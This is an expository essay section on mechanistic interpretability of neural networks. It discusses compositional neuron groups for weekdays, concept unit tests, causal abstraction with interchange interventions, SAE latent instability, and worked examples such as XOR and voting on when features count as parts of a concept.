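The car detector combines parts into a whole, but concepts also form hierarchies in which "Monday" is a kind of weekday. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for such hierarchies in MLP neurons. They recorded the activations of all neurons in a layer on $n$ tokens as a matrix $A$ and approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

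$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, defined as a weighted group of neurons, and training keeps only the largest weights (usually the top 1%). The entries of $Y$ are the strengths with which each feature contributes to each token. They can't be negative, so the method can only build up a token's activations by adding features.

To find broader features, Shafran and colleagues applied the same method to the features themselves, with fewer columns at each step (400, 200, 100 and 50). On sentences about units of time in GPT-2 Small, features for single days merged into features for the middle and the end of the week, and then into one for days in general. Because having fewer columns forces the method to merge features, the researchers also checked which neurons the original features used. The features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had some neurons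 of its own. They had little in common with randomly chosen features.

They then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" and measured the change in the model's scores for the names of the days. Three of the eight groups had these effects:

| Amplified neurons | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
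| Only Monday | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Only Thursday | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |

The core promotes all seven days, while each day's own neurons mainly select that day. If the effects of the core and the Monday neurons added up, "Monday" would gain 7.8 and the next highest day, Friday, would gain 5.2. Across all seven days, a day's own neurons raised the score of a different day in only 2 of 42 cases. Both were neighbouring days (Thursday's neurons raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's raised "Sunday"), which would make sense if the model also represents the order of the week.

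Here the network does the addition itself, without a researcher's intervention. Each MLP neuron has an output vector, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. When the core and the Monday neurons are active together, their contributions therefore add up in the residual stream.

To see whether such hierarchies are common, Shafran and colleagues collected 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members, such as a car and its tyres. They extracted features at two levels and linked each broader "parent" to the narrower "children" that contributed to it. They then amplified each feature and recorded which tokens became more likely. They defined coverage as the share of the children's top 10 tokens that are also among the parent's top 50.

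| Model | Parents tested | Coverage | Coverage with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The children's top tokens hardly overlapped, so a parent did not score well merely because all its children promoted the same words. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are systematic properties of the MLP and not artefacts of the factorisation. The gap between real and random families is large, but the control does not fully support this conclusion. The method builds a parent from what several children have in common, so amplifying the parent should promote some of their tokens even if the network has no such hierarchy, as with "cat plus car". A stricter control would merge randomly chosen children into an artificial parent and measure its coverage. Coverage was also below one half, so the average parent misses most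 of its children's strongest effects. The weekday experiment is more convincing because it tested the shared neurons separately from the ones that distinguish the days.

### Removing one part of a concept

If a network builds a concept from parts, removing one part should affect the concept in a specific way. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tests this idea with experiments based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for concepts. Fodor held that complex concepts get their content from their parts and that concepts act as causes in the mind.

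They used artificial images that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations had an invented name, such as "dax" for a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on other images. For each network, they trained linear probes to detect the individual properties and a linear classifier to predict the names.

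One test removes a property such as layout by projecting out the direction that best separates its values. With layout removed, a network that composes "dax" from its parts should be unable to tell a dax from a "slup", which differs only in layout, but should still be able to tell it from a "blick", which differs only in shape.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The predicted name fits the visible properties | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
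| Type | A probe for a property works in combinations it was not trained on | Passed, with about 75% accuracy after the least varied training |
| Modularity | After a property is removed, probes lose it but still find the others | Largely passed |
| Causation | After a property is removed, the classifier loses it but keeps the others | Failed by all five networks |

The last two results seem to conflict. After the layout direction was removed, the probes could no longer detect the layout, but the classifier still distinguished names that differed only in layout. Lovering and Pavlick infer that the classifier relied on a different part of the representation from the probes. If a network stores the layout in two places, and the probe uses one copy while the classifier uses the other, removing the first copy would disable the probe but not the classifier. The modularity test would then be easy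 to pass, because the experimenters would have removed exactly the information that the probe had learned to use.

They suggest that a network might represent the parts and also have a separate representation of the whole, "horizontal oval", which the classifier uses directly. If the network computes the whole from the parts in earlier layers, removing a part at the end would be too late to affect it. They looked for signs of this across layers. As expected, the networks could identify the properties in earlier layers than the combinations, and the classifier's overall accuracy was close to what the accuracies of the three probes predicted. But until the final layer, the probes and the classifier mostly made mistakes on different images. This doesn't settle whether the whole has its own representation, because the probes and the classifier might make different mistakes even when using the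 same unclear representation.

The failure is also weaker evidence against composition than it appears. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each property, so other directions could have carried the same information. When they removed more directions, performance fell for all properties, including the ones they wanted to keep. They point out that a failure can come from the removal method as well as from the network, and that a better method might change the result. They also tested only simple "and" combinations, so the results do not cover cases like "John loves Mary", where the order of the parts matters.

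### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction approaches the problem from the other direction. Researchers write down an algorithm with high-level variables, propose which parts of the network correspond to each variable, and test whether both respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "false" if only one does. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

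$$Y_1 = (X_1 \text{ matches } X_2), \qquad Y_2 = (X_3 \text{ matches } X_4), \qquad Z = (Y_1 \text{ equals } Y_2)$$

Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that four particular neurons represent $Y_2$. The researcher tests this by patching the activations of these neurons from one run into another, a method called an interchange intervention.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | Answer |
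|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base with $Y_2$ from the source | | | true | true | true |

The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "true", although both original answers were "false". This test is stricter than patching in a state that already leads to the desired output, because if the four neurons contained only the source's final answer, inserting their values could not produce "true".

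Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so for each variable there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. A network that Geiger and colleagues constructed by hand to follow the algorithm matched it on all of them. The score should be compared with a baseline, however, because a network that always answered "true" would score 56% on random shapes, where "true" is correct in five cases out of nine.

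Geiger and colleagues describe the step from network to algorithm as three operations. The researcher ignores neurons that correspond to no variable, merges neurons that correspond to the same variable, and merges activation values that stand for the same value of that variable. Merging neurons is like grouping several features under the label "Texas", but here the simplified model must predict how the network responds to interventions.

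The same condition applies to treating a unit as a switch, because "on" merges all activations above a threshold into one value. Merging them is a mistake if the next layer responds differently to weak and strong activations.

In trained networks, a variable usually doesn't correspond to a separate set of neurons. Researchers can then train a rotation of the layer's state so that the variable lies along a few of the new coordinates, and swap the values of those coordinates between inputs. With such a rotation, the same algorithm also describes a network that learned the shape task by training. But a trained mapping, like a trained probe, might itself compute part of what researchers attribute to the network.

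Sutter and others objected in 2025 that if researchers may use any mapping at all, the test becomes trivial to pass. The shape task shows how this can happen. Number the shapes 0, 1 and 2, and recode the second pair of inputs as

$$(x_3, x_4) \rightarrow \big(x_3,\ (x_4 - x_3) \bmod 3\big)$$

The new second coordinate is 0 exactly when the shapes match. If a researcher takes this coordinate from the source and converts back, the result is an ordinary pair of shapes that matches if and only if the source's pair did. Any network that solves the task will then give the predicted answer. The mapping performs the comparison, which is why $Y_2$ seems to be present in the raw input, before the network has computed anything.

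Restricting the mapping to rotations removes most of this freedom, but it assumes that the network represents the variable along straight directions. A negative result might mean only that this assumption was wrong. Swaps are therefore informative about composition only if the mapping is too simple to compute the variable itself, and researchers need an independent reason to think the restriction suits the network.

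### Parts that have parts

When the nodes in a circuit diagram are SAE latents, they depend on the dictionary, so they are not necessarily the basic parts of the computation. Barez and colleagues describe how a latent for the word "bank" in a small dictionary might split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. This would be an improvement, because the original latent mixed two meanings. In other cases, the larger dictionary only produces latents for particular words, such as one that responds to "bank" in any context. A node labelled "bank" in one circuit could therefore be two nodes in another circuit for the same model and behaviour.

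Shafran and colleagues argue that splitting need not be a by-product of training SAEs. If the features for the seven days share a core of neurons, a small dictionary might learn the core as "weekday", while a larger one learns the days separately. Both dictionaries would then reflect real structure in the network, at different levels of detail. This explanation is plausible for the weekdays, where interventions showed that the core and the individual neurons have different effects. It doesn't explain every case, because the reward for sparsity causes absorption, which also makes latents more specific.

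Even a narrow latent may not be basic, since Leask and others found in 2025 that latents can be decomposed into further ones. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the direction of the latent for "short" contains a component for "starts with S". Such a decomposition describes the geometry of the dictionary. Interventions on the components are needed to determine whether the network ever processes them separately.

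The features being combined can also change while the model stays the same. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an SAE several times on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. This is a serious problem for explanations that name several latents. If each latent had a 50% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, all three latents in a circuit would reappear only one time in eight. The real odds may be better, because frequent latents with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare and context-specific ones vary most.

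One possible solution is to train the language model to fit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes the model and dictionary together and keeps the dictionary's directions close to right angles to each other, so that each state can be broken down into features in only one way. This reduces the ambiguity in the altered model, but it does not show which parts the original model used.

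For the original model, researchers can repeat the analysis with several dictionaries. Barez and colleagues note that broad clusters of related features may be more consistent across seeds than individual features. So a claim that a model uses some group of Texas features to reach "Austin" could still hold in a new dictionary even if none of the individual latents reappeared there. The group would still need to pass the swap test in each dictionary, because researchers can label almost any set of latents "Texas".

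## Whether both requirements must be met before features are combined

A group of latents with the label "Texas" can pass a swap test even if nobody has tested its members one by one. A simple argument implies that researchers should have tested them first:

1. Parts explain a higher-level concept only if their states determine whether the concept is present.
2. A part that predicts nothing adds no information about the concept.
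3. Removing a part that has no causal effect leaves the concept unchanged.
4. Researchers should therefore check that each part is predictive and causally effective before they combine parts into an explanation.

The argument works well for simple cases such as the car detector, but less well when the effect of one part depends on the others.

### Three detectors and an inert fourth part

Suppose a network recognises a car only when its detectors for windows, body and wheels are all on. Each detector catches its part in 90% of car images, and the misses are independent. The network then recognises

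$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or 73% of cars. With ten such parts the figure would be 35%. For three parts to catch 90% of cars jointly, each would have to catch 96.5%. An error rate that is tolerable in a single detector can therefore ruin a combination, which is a good reason to measure the parts first.

But the individual scores do not determine the joint score. If all three detectors missed the same images, the network would recognise 90% of cars, and if no two ever missed the same image, it would recognise 70%. The joint score also depends on how the detectors are combined. A network that required only two of the three parts would recognise 97% of cars. If each detector also has a 10% false alarm rate, this network would wrongly report a car in 83% of images that show only two of the parts, compared with 8% for a network that required all three.

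The network might also have a fourth detector, for roads, whose weight in the car calculation is zero. This detector is predictive, because roads are common in pictures of cars, but a causal test would exclude it. A researcher who lists it as a part has to describe sixteen on/off patterns instead of eight, although the network's answer never depends on the road detector. The longer description may also be less accurate. If the researcher assumes that all four detectors must be on, and the road detector is independently on in 90% of car images, the description implies that the network recognises 66% of cars, when it actually recognises 73%.

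### Parts that determine a concept without explaining it

It is reasonable to require that the parts determine the whole, as long as this can be a matter of degree. The circuits that Marks and colleagues built from SAE latents needed the dictionaries' error terms to work properly, so the latents only partly determined the model's choice of verb.

However, parts can determine the whole without explaining it. Grindrod's strips of paper can be put back together to form every printed word, but they explain nothing about what the words mean. Different sets of parts can also determine the same concept. Together, "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" determine whether there is a cat just as well as "cat" does. Both mixtures carry information about cats, and if later layers use "cat", changing either mixture while holding the other fixed will change the output. Testing the parts in these ways therefore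 doesn't show which set is right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence about SAE features leaves open which mechanism they form.

### A part that predicts nothing about the whole

If "predictive" means "predictive of the whole", an unpredictive part can still add information. The standard example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Negation is a simple case. Let $a$ be 1 if a sentence contains "not", and let $b$ be 1 if its adjective is negative. Then $y = a \text{ XOR } b$ is 1 if the sentence as a whole is negative.

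| Sentence | $a$ | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It is bad" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "It is not good" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "It is not bad" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four sentences are equally common, half of the sentences with "not" are negative, and so are half of those without it, so knowing $a$ doesn't help predict $y$. Yet flipping $a$ flips $y$ in every row. A researcher who screened units by how well they predict negative sentences would discard the negation unit, which is needed to explain how the network gets the answer.

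Alone, $a$ and $b$ each provide 0 bits of information about $y$, but together they provide 1 bit. The method for handling redundant features in *MinShap* (2026) rules this case out by assuming that a feature that adds nothing to a small set of features also adds nothing to a larger set containing it. The paper describes this assumption as natural for SAE latents because their contributions roughly add up, but notes that interactions between latents can violate it. XOR is an extreme example of such an interaction.

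The exact result depends on the balance of the data. If only 30% of the adjectives were negative, 70% of the sentences with "not" would be negative, compared with 30% of the sentences without it, so $a$ would predict $y$. Few real datasets are perfectly balanced, but a part's score can still be far too low to reflect its role.

The negation unit predicts whether the sentence contains a negation. So a part should be required to predict its own concept, not the concept it helps to build. The definition from Barez and colleagues already has this form, since it ties each feature to a particular concept.

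XOR also creates a problem for causal tests that compare averages. If an experimenter sets $a$ to 1 for all four sentences, the answers for the first two change, but half of the answers are still "negative". The distribution of $y$ is the same as before, so

$$P(y \mid do(a := 1)) = P(y)$$

and the unit appears to have no effect. The experimenter has to compare the output for each input with and without the intervention.

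A part can also look unpredictive because researchers read it at the wrong position. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect of ablating individual latents with the effect implied by a probe that reads only the last token of the input. Zeroing the latent had a non-negligible effect in 548 combinations of a latent and a task. In 213 of these (39%), the latent was never active at the last token, so the probe implied that zeroing it would change nothing. Presumably the latents acted at earlier tokens and attention carried their effects forward. Mean ablation produced no such cases, because it also changes the latent's value at the last token. A probe limited to one position therefore cannot show whether these latents are predictive.

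### Parts that have an effect only as a group

If ablating a part changes nothing on any relevant input, a researcher can leave that part out, but may not be able to leave out several such parts at once. When a unit computes "a or b" and both inputs are on, removing either one leaves the output on, but removing both turns it off. The same problem arises if a later unit is on whenever at least three of its five inputs are on. When all five are on, removing any one or two changes nothing, but removing a third turns the unit off.

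Something like this may happen on a large scale in language models. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, treated every dimension of the residual stream as a switch with two states, positive and negative. They ran each token in a model's vocabulary through the model by itself and recorded the sign of every dimension. For a concept such as "animals", they then measured how well the sign of each dimension separated a set of example words from the rest of the vocabulary. If a dimension is positive for a share $p^+$ of the examples and a share $p^-$ of all other tokens, its score is

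$$\frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2}$$

A dimension that is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other tokens would score 0.85. Across up to 175 concepts in four models, the best dimension for each concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average. For random sets of words, the best dimension rarely scored above 0.65, so individual dimensions are clearly predictive.

Nalagatla and colleagues tested whether a concept's dimensions have a causal role by flipping their signs while the model was running. This lowered the model's scores for the concept's words by about 5 to 24 points, depending on the model. Flipping the same number of random dimensions, or those of another concept, had almost no effect. However, the drop appeared only when roughly 200 to 500 dimensions, out of 2,560 to 5,120, were flipped together. A researcher who tested these dimensions one at a time would have rejected all of them, even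 though they have a causal effect as a group.

The experiment doesn't establish that the dimensions work like votes. If a concept lies along a direction spread over hundreds of dimensions, flipping the sign of each one might have a real effect that is too small to notice. The experiment also covered only five concepts per model and measured only the scores of individual words, so it doesn't show that the models would write fluent text that avoids the concept. The intervention worked only near the output. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, it had an effect at layer 60 but not at layer 48. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that when they flip signs at an earlier layer, the layers between it and the output restore the pattern from the preceding text.

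They also found that the dimensions that best detect a concept are mostly not the ones that best promote it. They identified the promoting dimensions from the weights that turn the model's final state into word scores. The rank correlation between how well a dimension detects a concept and how well it promotes it was only 0.01 to 0.11, and the strongest promoting dimensions were barely better than chance at detection (AUROC of 0.55 to 0.61). When the researchers pushed the model towards the promoting signs through its attention layers, it brought up the concept in fluent text in 60 to 77% of trials, as rated by another language model. In three of the four models, the layers compared were far apart, which may exaggerate the difference. Even so, requiring every dimension to be good at both would probably exclude most of the dimensions that matter.

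Williams and colleagues describe representations as components that carry information and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. On that view, a dimension that only carries information or only drives behaviour might still be part of a representation that does both.

### Testing a group

Testing groups of units avoids some of these mistakes but requires a control, because removing many units at once is likely to do some damage whichever units they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) identified small sets of latents that a model reuses in tasks such as copying from its prompt. Ablating a whole set lowered accuracy more than ablating a matched random set of the same size, so the selected latents contribute as a group. The paper cautions that the effect of a single latent might still vary between prompts, for example with the word the model has to copy.

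*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a different result from the same kind of control, using SAEs trained on the activations of a recurrent network, which repeatedly updates its own state. Ablating latents changed the network's behaviour, but ablating the most active ones had no greater effect than ablating the same number at random. The network may spread its computation over many latents, or activation strength may be a poor guide to which ones matter. In either case, the experiment shows that the latents capture something the network uses, but it doesn't identify which latents are responsible.

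A test of a single part can also fail because of how the experimenter runs it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that researchers usually count a learned direction as matching a known feature even if it points the opposite way, since the two are equally informative. But the sign matters for interventions. In one test model, the matching direction pointed the wrong way, so trying to turn the feature on pushed the output into the range that ReLU sets to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0, even though the match was real. Redundancy can also hide a part's role, so *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering to ablating single latents.

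### Which comes first, the parts or the whole

The argument for testing parts first depends on features coming before the things built from them. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz defend a version of this order in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first level, a model forms features that work like concepts, such as one for Michael Jordan and one for basketball players. At the second, it connects these features to represent the fact that Jordan is a basketball player. At the third, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact circuit that captures the principle behind them.

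Beckmann and Queloz set demanding requirements for comparing a feature to a concept, because the higher levels depend on the features. The Golden Gate Bridge latent meets all three. It is sensitive to the bridge, since it responds to images and to descriptions in different languages. It is also specific, since only the bridge produces its strongest activations, and it has a causal role, as Golden Gate Claude showed. A single latent can therefore meet every requirement, but this one is unusually prominent.

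Beckmann and Queloz also give a reason why a learned feature that predicts something about the input should normally affect what the model writes. They argue that training rewards a language model only for predicting text, so the model learns to distinguish two kinds of input only if the distinction improves its output. But this applies only to distinctions that training creates. A unit can also predict a concept that the model has not learned to use, as the single-word latents in untrained networks do.

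A different proposal defines features as whatever a network combines when it takes advantage of compositional structure in its data. On this view, researchers can't identify the features without knowing the distribution of the data and the strategy the network has learned. Neurons often aren't features because the data vary along a curved surface whose natural coordinates don't line up with the neurons. The proposal explains what is wrong with "cat plus car" if the network uses "cat" and "car" separately and never uses the mixture. It also means that researchers can't establish that something is a feature before finding out what the network combines.

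However, researchers need candidate parts to find out what a network combines. In practice they would have to guess at the parts, look for a computation that uses them, and then revise the parts. Another problem is that the definition would exclude a unit that affects the output directly and never combines with anything else, even if that unit reliably tracked a concept and controlled the model's behaviour.

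Lewis Smith questions what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a large enough catalogue of understandable features, each with its own direction, would completely describe a model. He accepts that many such features exist, but doubts that everything a model does can be broken down into them. For example, a program may need a counter to track how often it has repeated a step. The counter may not correspond to anything in the input or output, so its meaning is clear only to someone who understands the program. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate such a unit might conclude that it represents nothing. "Number of repetitions so far" is a perfectly good concept, but the researcher can test whether the unit predicts it only after analysing the whole computation.

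Smith also argues that a system can know something without having a separate state that represents it. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave that move a better expected result. The program stores its choice, but it may have no internal state that represents the reasons. Requiring parts to be predictive and causally effective would not help here, because the explanation lies in the search as a whole. This is a good objection to the idea that every explanation consists of features, but it does not show that explanations that use features need no tests.

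Grindrod questions whether features are more basic than the things they supposedly make up. If word meanings consist of features, "king" might combine "masculine", "royal" and "leader". He tests this idea against a problem raised by Jerry Fodor. If the meaning of "red" consists of "coloured" plus whatever distinguishes red from other colours, "coloured" seems to add nothing, because anything that picks out red already implies being coloured. By the rule about removing parts, "coloured" would then not be a part of "red", although everything red is coloured. Graded activations make the problem worse, because it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal".

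Grindrod does not claim to solve this problem. He rejects the view that features compose word meanings mainly because the latents researchers find are too specific to be basic ingredients. He instead defends holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. In a language model, these relations appear as distances, with similar words close together. Features have the same kind of relations, so he places them on the same level as words.

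If holism is right, testing a feature in isolation can't fully settle what it means. But a network can compute one thing from another even if neither is more basic. "Texas" is no simpler than "Austin", yet swapping the Texas features for California ones changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". So holism is a reason to be cautious about feature labels, but not to reject causal explanations that use features.

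### The weaker requirement

The negation unit, the inputs to "or" and the inputs to a vote have something in common that the road detector lacks. Each of them makes a difference for at least one setting of the other parts. Let $r$ be a setting of the other parts and $y(u, r)$ the state of the whole. A part $u$ belongs in the explanation only if there is some $r$ for which

$$y(u = \text{on},\ r) \neq y(u = \text{off},\ r)$$

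The usual tests are poor indicators of whether this condition holds. In the table, the inputs to the first four rules are independent, and each is on half the time.

| Part | Does it predict the whole? | Effect of removing it when all parts are on | When does it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to "a and b" | Yes | Whole turns off | When the other input is on |
| Input to "a or b" | Yes | None | When the other input is off |
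| Input to "a XOR b" | No | Whole turns on | Always |
| Input to "at least three of five" | Yes | None | When exactly two others are on |
| Road detector with zero weight | Yes, if roads and cars occur together | None | Never |

Researchers still have to decide which settings count. If they allow any values, they may admit dormant directions, which affect the output only in states that never occur in normal operation. If they allow only settings that do occur in normal operation, they may miss copies of the same information that always agree. For instance, if all five voters are always on or off together, no natural input has exactly two others on. It makes more sense to treat such copies as one part and change them together.

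Both requirements still apply, but in a weaker form. The parts should jointly predict the higher-level concept, and changing the parts should change that concept in the way the explanation implies. Each part, or each group of copies, should also predict its own concept and have an effect in at least one relevant setting. Researchers can start combining parts before they have this evidence, but they need it before they claim to have explained the higher-level concept.

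Testing each part first is still a sensible shortcut when the parts contribute separately, as in a sum, because the effect of one part then does not depend on the others. When the parts interact, it is hard to prove that one of them has no effect. A part can be included if it makes a difference in one setting of the other parts, but ruling it out would require checking every setting. That is 512 settings for each part when there are ten on/off parts, and about 550 billion when there are forty.
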